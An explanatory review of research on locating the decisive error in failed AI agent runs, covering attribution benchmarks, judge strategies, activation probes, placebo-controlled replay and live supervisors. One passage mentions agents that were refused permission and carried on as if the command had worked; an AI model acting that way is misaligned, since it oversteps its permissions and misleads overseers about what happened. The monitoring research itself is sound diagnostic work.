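Who&When, the benchmark that established this line of research, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Algorithms assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, and people designed the teams in the other 58, which average 29. The definition of the decisive step refers to what would have happened if that step had been corrected, but the labels come from people who read the logs and judged this for themselves.

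The study tested three ways of using a judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole record at once and names a step. In step-by-step judging, it reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers decisive. In binary search, it decides which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this within that half until one step is left.

The budget session illustrates a weakness in each strategy. A judge reading step by step would see the figures 4,500 and 5,400 at turn 3, but would have to decide whether the mistake mattered before seeing turn 40. A judge using binary search might choose turns 21 to 40 because they include the refusal, and could then never return to turn 3. A judge reading everything at once would avoid both problems, but would have to find one mismatch among 40 turns that otherwise agree.

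Naagarajan and Streif report that the original step accuracies were 25.5 per cent on the algorithm-generated runs and 8.8 per cent on the hand-crafted ones. Newer models do much better, even without a special method.

### Checking constraints and following dependencies

Checking each step against explicit requirements first can help the judge. AgentRx, a 2026 method that Deng and colleagues tested, generates constraints for the task, looks for steps that violate them, and passes the violations to a judge as evidence. For the budget assistant, one useful constraint would require the recorded amount to equal the amount in the user's message. Another would require each new total to equal the old total plus the recorded amount. Turn 3 violates the first constraint, but no turn violates the second. The method therefore depends on having the right constraint, since checking only the additions would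 find no error.

Other methods trace where each step got its information. FALAT first works out how the task should go, using the instructions, the available tools and the failed answer but not the agent's intermediate work. This guards against records in which everything after the first mistake is consistent with it. FALAT then picks out suspicious steps and classifies the relations between them. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. If a step only builds on a value that was already wrong, FALAT assigns the blame to the step that introduced the value. If a later step corrected an error, or nothing used the erroneous result, FALAT drops that error. It keeps at most three candidates and assesses whether fixing each would have produced the expected answer.

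FALAT's best step accuracy on Who&When was 46.0 per cent for the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1 per cent for the hand-crafted ones. CHIEF, an earlier method that also builds a graph of causes, scored 37.3 and 17.0 per cent in the same study.

DeFA links steps in two ways. Some links follow from how the agents communicate, such as a tool request and its result. Others record that a step used earlier content, as when a calculation uses a number from a search result. DeFA uses these links to find steps that may violate the task, and to trace where their errors came from and what later steps did with them. It then asks a model to choose among these steps. When a record is long, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the rest.

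Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many films appear in two top-ten lists. An agent retrieves a ranking at step 12, another agent compares the lists at step 16, and the system answers five at step 19. The ranking has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. The agent at step 16 counted *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*, so it missed one of the six shared films. Tracing back from step 19 shows that the answer repeats the result of step 16, which does not match the ranking retrieved at step 12. DeFA therefore identifies step 16 as the source of the error, in agreement with the human label.

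The table shows results for several methods, all with GLM-5.2 as the judge. The last column covers 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which the errors are planted.

| Method | Who&When: exact step (%) | Who&When: within one step (%) | Who&When Pro: exact step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 17.9 | 46.7 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Binary search | 31.5 | 44.6 | 64.3 |
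| AgentRx | 38.6 | 51.6 | 68.0 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 57.1 | 80.3 |

DeFA also came first with two other models, at 48.9 and 50.0 per cent on Who&When, so its lead doesn't depend on one judge. But the second column shows that part of the gap comes from near misses. A judge reading the whole record was off by exactly one step in nearly 29 per cent of runs. Such an answer is almost as useful as the exact one to a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

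### Trained tracers and internal activations

Researchers can also train a small model for the task instead of prompting a general one. *AgenTracer* describes a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on failed runs, produced by replaying recorded runs with changes and by inserting faults into them. On Who&When, it did up to 18.18 per cent better than much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old.

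ReCast passes the record through a language model and collects the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for each step, rather than asking it for an answer. A smaller network is then trained to rank the steps from these activations. The training data come from 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. ReCast beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 percentage points on Who&When's algorithm-generated runs and by 9.19 on the hand-crafted ones.

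SOAP, the method introduced in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), needs no labelled steps for training, though it uses some labels to choose settings. It scores each step by how unusual its activations are. However, the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps on failed attempts to get back. A method that scores each step separately would tend to choose one of those attempts. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention weights to estimate which earlier steps a later step drew on, and passes part of the later step's score back to them. With a model of 9 billion parameters, it identified the right step in 47.6 per cent of algorithm-generated runs and 34.5 per cent of hand-crafted ones.

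That success is a little surprising, because Li and colleagues found that attention patterns did not reveal which reply had spoiled a conversation. But SOAP uses attention only to connect steps it has already scored another way.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared small models' answers with the information in their activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations for each step and estimates whether that step is the decisive one. However they prompted it, Qwen2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14.3 per cent of algorithm-generated runs, while a probe on the same model identified it in 47.6 per cent. They then located the parts of the model that attend most to the failing step and connected them to the parts that produce the answer, which raised the model's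 own accuracy to 30.2 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. This could explain the probe's advantage, but the probe, unlike the prompted model, was also trained on labelled examples. Part of its advantage may come from learning how this benchmark's annotators tend to choose which step to mark as the error.

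### The best current results

Zheng and colleagues also prompted leading commercial models directly.

| Model | Algorithm-generated runs: exact step (%) | Hand-crafted runs: exact step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9 | 28.6 |

The percentages are consistent with tests of 63 and 28 runs, so each run in the last column is worth 3.6 points and the order of the models there means little. Weighted by number of runs, GPT-5.6 Terra's scores in the two columns average about 47 per cent, compared with DeFA's 52.7 per cent on all 184 runs. A strong model with a plain prompt therefore comes close to the best specialised method, and both find the exact step about half the time. Nobody has published Who&When scores for the strongest models released since, such as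 Claude Fable 5.2.

Naming the responsible agent is easier. DeFA did so in 72.3 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82.1 per cent of the hand-crafted ones. This is little help with a session like the budget example, which has only one agent.

Comparisons across studies need caution, because the same method can score very differently when different researchers test it. On the algorithm-generated runs, CHIEF scored 37.3 per cent when Rafi and colleagues tested it. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it, it scored 25.9 per cent with GPT-4o and 17.5 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model. The runs are also shorter than the sessions in which delayed failures are hardest to trace.

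### Planted errors with known positions

The labels in Who&When are opinions about what would have happened. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove that uncertainty by starting from runs that succeeded. The researchers replay such a run exactly up to a chosen step, cause an error there, and let the agent continue. If the agent then fails, they know where the error is. They produced 12,326 failed runs this way from 26 existing benchmarks, covering text, images and video.

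This is a good answer to the labelling problem. A step is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that point, and the original run took the correct action and succeeded. However, the errors are artificial. The researchers cause each one by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at the chosen step, and the resulting text may differ from what an agent writes when it goes wrong by itself.

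Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that it does differ. They trained a simple word-counting classifier to score each step without seeing the task or any other step, so it couldn't notice when one step contradicted another. It still picked the planted error in all 311 runs from ALFAgent, one of the benchmark's agent systems, and in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs from another, smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read the whole record, found 58.8 per cent of the ALFAgent errors.

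ALFAgent's runs had a second cue to the error's location. When the agent resumed after a planted error, its steps contained no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained four judges on these labels, and all scored at least 99.7 per cent. The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the steps that lacked it, without moving the error. The trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points.

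So the cues mainly endanger methods that learn from planted errors. The prompted judges did not seem to rely on them, and rewording the faulty step barely changed their scores. AgenTracer learned partly from planted errors, but Xu and Gao did not test it, so it is unknown whether it has the same weakness.

A third benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural failures, which allows a direct comparison.

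| Method | Planted errors found (%) | Natural errors found (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3 8B | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural failures. On natural errors, the kind that matters in practice, GPT-4.1 is far ahead. The type of task may explain part of this pattern, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the failures in tasks with tools were natural. When Xu and Gao looked only at the tasks with tools, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 45.7 to 12.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

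These results make DeFA's score of 80.3 per cent on Who&When Pro hard to interpret. With the same model, even the simplest strategy scored about 70 per cent on Who&When Pro, against 18 per cent on Who&When. Planted errors may be easier to recognise, or the human labels in Who&When may be less reliable, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 long failures that occurred naturally, mostly in programming and command-line tasks. It avoids the artificial cues, but its labels again depend on judgement.

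### Always naming the last step

A method can also score well by exploiting where the labels tend to fall. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step, without reading the record. On three sets of failed customer-service runs from τ-bench, it was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time and beat every other method they tried. Most of the failures were omissions, which are labelled at the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run.

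The researchers then checked every failed run in a larger collection of Llama 3.1 8B runs for a step that had actually made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (36 per cent of failures on airline tasks and 2 per cent on retail tasks). When they tested the last-step rule only on failures with a verified decisive step, it did hardly better than guessing.

Their remedy is to report how far a method exceeds the best simple rule, or

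L = (accuracy of the method) − (accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step, whichever is best).

On Who&When, the best simple rules score only about 16 per cent on the algorithm-generated runs and 12 per cent on the hand-crafted ones, so position alone can't explain a score of 52.7 per cent. But the original result on hand-crafted runs, 8.8 per cent, was worse than always naming the last step would have scored.

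The same study shows how much a judge's score can depend on how the decisive step is defined. On two of the sets of airline runs, Mistral Small 24B agreed with the labels 41 and 5 per cent of the time. The researchers then told it that, when an agent simply stops, the decisive step is the point where it gives up, and its scores rose to 85 and 31 per cent. The model had not become better at reading the record. Like GPT-4o, it had probably been choosing an earlier mistake that led the agent to give up, which a developer would more likely want to know about. Even with the clarified definition, it scored lower than the last-step rule, which scored 88 per cent on the first set and 67 per cent on the second.

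### Disagreement between judges

Better models don't necessarily agree about what went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four judges to identify the first mistake in each of 57 runs by a programming agent. The agent had failed in 47 runs and succeeded in 10.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra chose the same step in 52 runs, but they are closely related models. Among clearly different models, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, in 21 runs. GPT-5.5, o3 and GPT-6.1 Sol all agreed in only 3 runs. Allowing a margin of three steps raised the agreement between GPT-5.5 and o3 only from 21 runs to 24.

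The two GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. These may be real mistakes that the agent recovered from, but they can't have caused a failure. GPT-5.5 and o3 reported fewer mistakes in the successful runs (4 and 3, respectively), but found none in 11 and 13 of the failed runs.

A person with a background in software engineering and Claude Opus 5.5 each labelled 40 of the runs under conditions meant for human annotators. They reported a mistake in at most one of the successful runs, but chose the same step in only 15 of 30 failed ones. Even so, they agreed more closely with each other than either did with any of the four judges. Shen and colleagues also re-ran the agent from just before and just after the steps that the four judges had named. At 66 per cent of those steps, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it.

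Part of this disagreement comes from the question the judges were asked. They had to name the first mistake, which may not be the decisive one, and a long programming run may contain many small mistakes. People agree much more on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators decided whether a failed programming run was the agent's fault or was caused by a defect in the task. Their agreement was 0.929, on a scale where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect. A judge that could run code and tests reached 0.833 with GPT-5.2 Codex.

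### Records with several errors

A single label also leaves out much of what went wrong. TRAIL is a collection of agent records in which human annotators marked each error they found with its category and location. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked error in 81.1 per cent of its 143 failed records, with an average of about four. This fits Turn Surgery's finding that more than one reply often influenced the outcome.

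MAST, by contrast, classifies failures without locating them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that it distinguishes 14 ways that teams of agents fail, based on more than 1,600 records. These fall under poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. A developer can learn from such a classification that agents often skip verification, which may be worth fixing even if nobody knows the decisive step in each run.

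Finding every error is much harder than finding one. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) told judges which categories of error tend to follow which others. The judge first lists the errors it finds, then looks again for the ones that usually follow them. On TRAIL's research tasks, this raised GPT-oss-120B's score for identifying both the category and the location of errors from 4.6 to 9.5 per cent. On TRAIL's programming tasks, the score was zero either way. The patterns came from all the annotated records, including the test records, so the gains might be smaller on new records.

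### The first failure and the session log

hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025) gives a simpler rule for developers who debug conversations by hand. They first decide whether the whole conversation met the user's goal, then mark only the earliest failure, because later ones often result from it. In the budget session, a reader following this rule would find the failure at turn 3, provided they compared each recorded amount with the user's message. The rule can mislead when the earliest mistake was harmless, but fixing a harmless mistake takes little effort, and the developer can look for the next one if the problem remains.

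The same advice includes reproducing the failure in the smallest possible test. A developer could give the budget assistant a total of 3,000 and an invoice for 4,500 in one message. If it records 5,400 again, the long conversation did not contribute to the mistake. If it records the correct amount, the conversation may have contributed, or the original error may have happened by chance.

Finding the cause this way requires an adequate log. hamel.dev recommends giving each session an identifier and recording the source and position of every message. In Wu's personal assistant, the system saved a watchdog's alert with the wrong source, as if the assistant had written it. This misled the model and would have misled anyone reading the history. Huo and colleagues list four things to record at each step: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action actually taken, and the result. The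 last two let an investigator recognise when an agent issued a command, was refused permission and carried on as if the command had worked.

The log should also contain the exact text the model received at each step, which may differ from the conversation the user saw. The bug in Claude Code deleted earlier reasoning before the model read the history, so a log of the visible messages would have looked complete. For the same reason, the log should include every summary that compaction produced, the messages each summary replaced, and every change to a memory file.

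Long logs also make the cause harder to find. Huo and colleagues note that a single task can produce more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. A common log format helps because programs can then filter the steps and follow the links between them. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, now includes conventions for language models and agents.

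Text alone may not be enough to find the cause of a failure when an agent works by looking at a screen or moving through a simulated room. *Fine-MFA* (2026) examines 270 failed runs of this kind, and diagnosing 145 of them required the images as well as the text. The runs on computer screens had a median length of 167 steps, with 155 different images, so a developer who stores only the text to save space may be discarding evidence needed for the diagnosis.

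## What does re-running a session from an earlier point show?

If turn 3 caused the refusal at turn 40, the session should have gone well had the assistant recorded 4,500. An investigator can test this with counterfactual replay, which means restoring the session to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue.

### One replay, step by step

For the budget session, the procedure would be:

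1. Restore everything as it was just before the reply at turn 3, including any files or accounts the assistant had changed.
2. Replace the reply with one that records 4,500.
3. Let the same model continue with the same settings several times.
4. Restore the same point again, put back the original reply with 5,400, and let the model continue the same number of times.

The last step is the placebo replay, which re-runs the session with nothing changed to measure how often it succeeds anyway. Without it, a recount at turn 40 that came out right by chance would look like evidence for the diagnosis.

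Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the difference between the two success rates causal repair:

R(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's original action at step t, a′ is the replacement, k is the number of continuations of each kind, and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose all five continuations with 4,500 approve the 700 invoice, and one of the five placebo continuations does. The causal repair is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or +80 percentage points. The unedited replays in Turn Surgery and the paired tests of compaction follow the same logic.

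When a session is re-run with a change, the agent has to produce the later steps again, because the recorded ones come from a run without that change. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested the shortcut of reusing recordings. A second model took over partway through runs of programming tasks, and Gonuguntla compared the actual result with a prediction from that model's own recorded attempt at the same task. Nearly all runs failed, so the prediction was usually right, but it was wrong in all five cases where the predicted or actual result was a success.

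### The effect of one step, and of two together

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures a step's effect without needing anyone to supply a correction. The software keeps everything before the step, has the same model generate the step's action again many times, and records how much the share of bad outcomes changes.

Redoing an early step means redoing all the later ones, which complicates the results. Suppose the budget assistant misreads the third invoice one time in ten. If the software redoes turn 1, it also redoes turn 3, and about nine sessions in ten go well, so turn 1 appears to matter as much as turn 3. If it redoes turn 12, the 5,400 is already in the history and nearly every session fails.

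Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a new choice still makes a measurable difference, which is turn 3 in this case. But if the assistant added up the invoices again in three of every ten re-runs from turn 40, the latest such step would be turn 40. The rule therefore identifies the last step at which the run could still be rescued, whereas the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have rescued it.

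Some errors cause a failure only when combined. In an earlier variant of the budget session, the assistant recorded two invoices 300 too high, at turns 3 and 12, and correcting either would have prevented the refusal. Suppose it would repeat each mistake three times in ten if it redid that turn.

| Recorded amounts kept | Chance of the wrong refusal (%) |
|---|---|
| Both | 100 |
| Turn 3 only | 30 |
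| Turn 12 only | 30 |
| Neither | 9 |

Redoing turn 3 alone lowers the risk by 70 points, and so does redoing turn 12 alone. Those effects add up to 140 points, yet redoing both lowers the risk by only 91. To divide the 91 points, Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit for a joint result:

φᵢ = the average, over all orders of the steps, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Here S is the set of steps that come before step i in a given order, and v(S) is the chance of failure when the software keeps the steps in S as recorded and redoes the rest. Keeping turn 3 raises the chance of failure by 21 percentage points if it comes first in the order (from 9% to 30%) and by 70 if it comes second (from 30% to 100%). Turn 3's share is the average of the two, 45.5 points, and turn 12's share is the same.

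Shah tested the method on an artificial case with the same structure and the same total effect of 0.91. The method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for two of the steps, and close to zero for a third, irrelevant step. The only other test was also artificial, and tools with lasting effects were out of scope, so it is unknown how well the method works on real sessions.

### Searching for a step that can be repaired

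Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for repairs directly. For each step before the final answer, a language model proposes three replacements, and the software works out how the rest of the run would go. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

CRS(i) = 1 if at least one replacement of step i leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

If several replacements succeed, CausalFlow keeps the smallest edit. When the old and new versions have the same length, it measures the size of an edit by the share of tokens that match position by position, so changing one token in ten gives a score of 0.9.

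CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent) on mathematics, programming and web-search tasks. But a successful repair is weak evidence that the changed step caused the failure. There was no placebo, and repeated attempts could succeed by chance, as in Turn Surgery. On the programming tasks, a method that had the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer, without identifying any step, repaired 80.3 per cent of failures, compared with 41.2 per cent for CausalFlow.

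The web-search results are weaker still. CausalFlow used a language model to predict whether each repair would work, rather than re-running the agent, and the model proposing repairs had access to the correct answer. Withholding that answer lowered the result by 21 percentage points on one benchmark, where CausalFlow had repaired only 21.9 per cent of failures.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-ran teams of agents after rewriting the plan or an instruction at a suspected point of failure. They ran each change three times, also without a placebo. In 99 tests on research tasks from Who&When, the runs supported 16 of the suspected causes, partly supported 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 tests were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool to do so.

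*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis. Its method tests a suspected step by applying a correction designed for that diagnosis. Whether the outcome changes then helps decide which step is named as the cause. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the study included placebo and wrong-step controls but did not explain how the software restored the earlier state.

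### Thirteen models diagnose 62 failures

Canale and Soulis used placebo-corrected replay to test how well models diagnose failures. Their runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop, where an agent pays refunds, cancels orders, emails customers and corrects stock records. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

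The study included only failures that the agent tended to repeat. The agent had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task, and then succeed in no more than one of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. All 62 came from small models, including 41 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Each of 13 models read the whole record of a run it knew had failed, then chose one step and a replacement action for it. The models could not send the agent advice, because the software removed or shortened any free text. The original agent then continued the run from that step five times after the replacement action and five times after its own action.

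| Diagnosing model | Success after the change (%) | Causal repair (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8 | +51.3 | 40 to 63 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5 | +48.4 | 38 to 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.3 | +48.4 | 37 to 60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.5 | +47.1 | 35 to 59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6 | +45.2 | 35 to 55 |
| GLM 5.3 | 49.0 | +45.2 | 36 to 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | +42.9 | 33 to 53 |
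| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7 | +42.9 | 32 to 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2 | +42.3 | 31 to 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.8 | +38.4 | 28 to 48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.7 | +37.1 | 26 to 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7 | +36.1 | 26 to 47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5 | +32.3 | 22 to 43 |
| None: random step, original action | 27.7 | −0.6 | −2 to 0 |

The order of the models means little because none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5's result rose from +32.3 to +47.4 when Canale and Soulis raised the setting.

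Individual diagnoses are even less certain than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74 per cent of them, and its score on a single failure changed by an average of 21 points.

The last row shows why a placebo is necessary. When the software restored a random step and repeated the agent's own action, the agent then succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. Someone who re-ran each failure once from a random point would appear to fix more than a quarter of them without changing anything.

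Recovery was rarer at the steps the models chose, where correcting for the placebo lowered their scores by about 2 to 12 points. That is still enough to change the models' order, since DeepSeek V4 Pro would rank fourth instead of ninth on raw success. On another set of failures that Canale and Soulis cite, plain reruns succeeded only 6.9 per cent of the time, so researchers have to measure the rerun success rate for each set.

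No model repaired 5 of the 62 failures. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, which a single action may not be able to undo.

### A refund case with 44 steps

The models differed most on a run in which a customer wanted compensation for late deliveries. At step 42 the agent paid a refund of €2.66, at step 43 it emailed the customer, and at step 44 it declared the task finished. The checking program reported only one fault, a missing or incomplete email.

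| Step changed | Replacement | Diagnosing models | Success after the change | Placebo success | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | New email | Seven, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | New email | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up an order | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
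| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a step one away from the faulty email, which a benchmark with a one-step margin would have accepted. But the checking program had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so Gemini's change introduced a new error. The agent had no tool for reversing a refund, and every continuation failed.

The placebo at step 42 succeeded three times, probably because the agent wrote a new email each time. The placebo at step 43 repeated the faulty email.

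Five continuations of each kind are too few to measure the effect of a single change precisely. If Gemini's change had made no difference, all three successes would still have fallen in the placebo group by chance one time in twelve. The evidence that a new email helps is much stronger, since the nine models that proposed one succeeded in 43 of their 45 continuations.

### An effective repair and the original cause

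A high causal repair score for a step shows that changing that step can repair the run, but the failure may have begun earlier. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, and so could making it pay the right amount at step 40.

In the budget session, if the test ended at turn 40, replacing that turn's refusal with an approval would score as well as correcting turn 3, but it would leave the assistant's total wrong. So the choice of repair depends on both the score and what happens after the test ends.

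Models that choose the same step in a failed session are not always equally good at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models chose in 87 per cent of the failures, more often than any other model, but it came eighth on causal repair. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to replace the last action every time, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

To find where the error began, an investigator can run placebo replays from successive points in the session. In the budget session, replays would usually succeed if they started before turn 3 and fail if they started after it.

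### Diagnosis afterwards and supervision during the run

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run up to that point, without knowing how it would end. It could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once. The researchers mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 successful ones and deducted 5 points for each intervention.

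Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best net score, +29.1, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, with +27.5. Four of the supervisors also diagnosed the same failures afterwards. The table gives their average causal repair on the failing runs, before subtracting the penalty for intervening.

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live supervision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
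| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference is statistically reliable. It tended to intervene earlier than the other supervisors, and 81 per cent of its interventions on failing runs made the agent look something up, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the others. An agent that has just read the right document can still make the same mistake later, when the supervisor has already used its only intervention.

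The supervisors were good at telling failing runs from successful ones. They intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in 1 to 8 of the 25 successful ones. This result is much more hopeful than the near-chance scores of the early-warning monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. But the supervisors' task was easier in one respect, because Canale and Soulis had removed runs with uncertain outcomes, keeping failures that rarely recovered and successes that rarely failed.

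Most of the successful runs also came from a stronger agent that produced none of the failures, so the supervisors might have recognised its style. To check this, Canale and Soulis added six successes by the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms in 8 per cent of cases involving the weaker agents' successes and 18 per cent involving the stronger agent's, so they were not simply distrusting the weaker agents.

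### Identical snapshots that diverge

All these comparisons depend on the software actually restoring the earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from simulated tasks in which tools failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment.

Each state was restored five times. The copies were identical to the saved snapshot, started from the same random seed, and agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they diverged from the original live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

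The missing information was the position in the sequence of random numbers. A seed produces a fixed sequence, and the live run had already used some of the numbers before the snapshot. The restored copies restarted the sequence, so their tools failed at different moments than in the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 states matched the live run. They also matched when the software rebuilt the state by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning.

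The final grade was the same in every case, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A check of final results would therefore have missed the problem. A language model might react differently to a failed call, but the experiment did not test that.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps in AppWorld, the environment that Min and colleagues used to study compaction. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the same printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the extra mismatches under the declared settings were differences in the printed text about login tokens. Counting only database changes and test results, 66 runs matched with the declared settings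 and 70 with the resets.

Passing all three checks still didn't guarantee the same state. In one case, two reconstructions passed, but the agent's current login token matched its original one in the first reconstruction and not in the second. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to use the original one. The first reconstruction rejected the request, while the second accepted it and changed a playlist. An agent continuing from these two points could get different results for reasons unrelated to the correction under test, though the study doesn't show how often this happens.

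### A proposed standard for evidence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should test that claim by re-running the session. The tester restores an earlier state, removes, replaces or re-attributes the suspected text, and lets the agent continue several times. The tester should also measure how accurate the restoration was. A method that predicts the result without re-running is acceptable if researchers have validated it against real replays.

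A replay certificate measures how accurately a run has been restored. It compares an unedited restored run with the live run or with one rebuilt separately from the recorded steps. Agreement among restored copies is not enough, because they may all share the same omission. Researchers should set the required level of agreement in advance. A claim about an exact sequence of events requires the runs to match exactly, while a claim about a success rate requires the rates to agree within a stated margin.

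Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such certificate reported for any of the methods they reviewed, including DoVer, REFLECT, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay. ReplayRCA, which they did not discuss, comes close. Its software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte before it makes a change. Such an exact match is easier to get in a simulation with no randomness of its own than in most real systems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the full standard themselves.

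### Edited history and damage in the world

The standard also requires researchers to be clear about what they change. Suppose the budget assistant had entered 5,400 in the company's accounts as well as in its reply. An investigator could correct the reply, the accounts, or both.

If the investigator corrects only the reply and leaves the accounts wrong, the re-run measures the effect of what the assistant sees. An assistant that then reads its total from the accounts will still refuse the 700 invoice, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that turn 3 didn't matter. The mismatch is also artificial, because an assistant that had really written 4,500 would probably have entered 4,500 in the accounts. Pakhomov and colleagues' grid test showed that such a mismatch can do harm.

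To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the investigator has to re-run the session from a point before it happened or correct both the history and the accounts. For someone deciding how to rescue a session already in progress, a useful test would start with the accounts as they are and compare ways of telling the assistant that they are wrong.

### Users and services that can't be replayed

Researchers can reset a simulated shop to an earlier step as often as they like, but they can't undo an email sent to a real customer, and a website may have changed since the original run. A developer also can't send five real refunds to find out which correction works best. Replaying such actions requires copies of the services involved, and the copies may behave differently from the originals.

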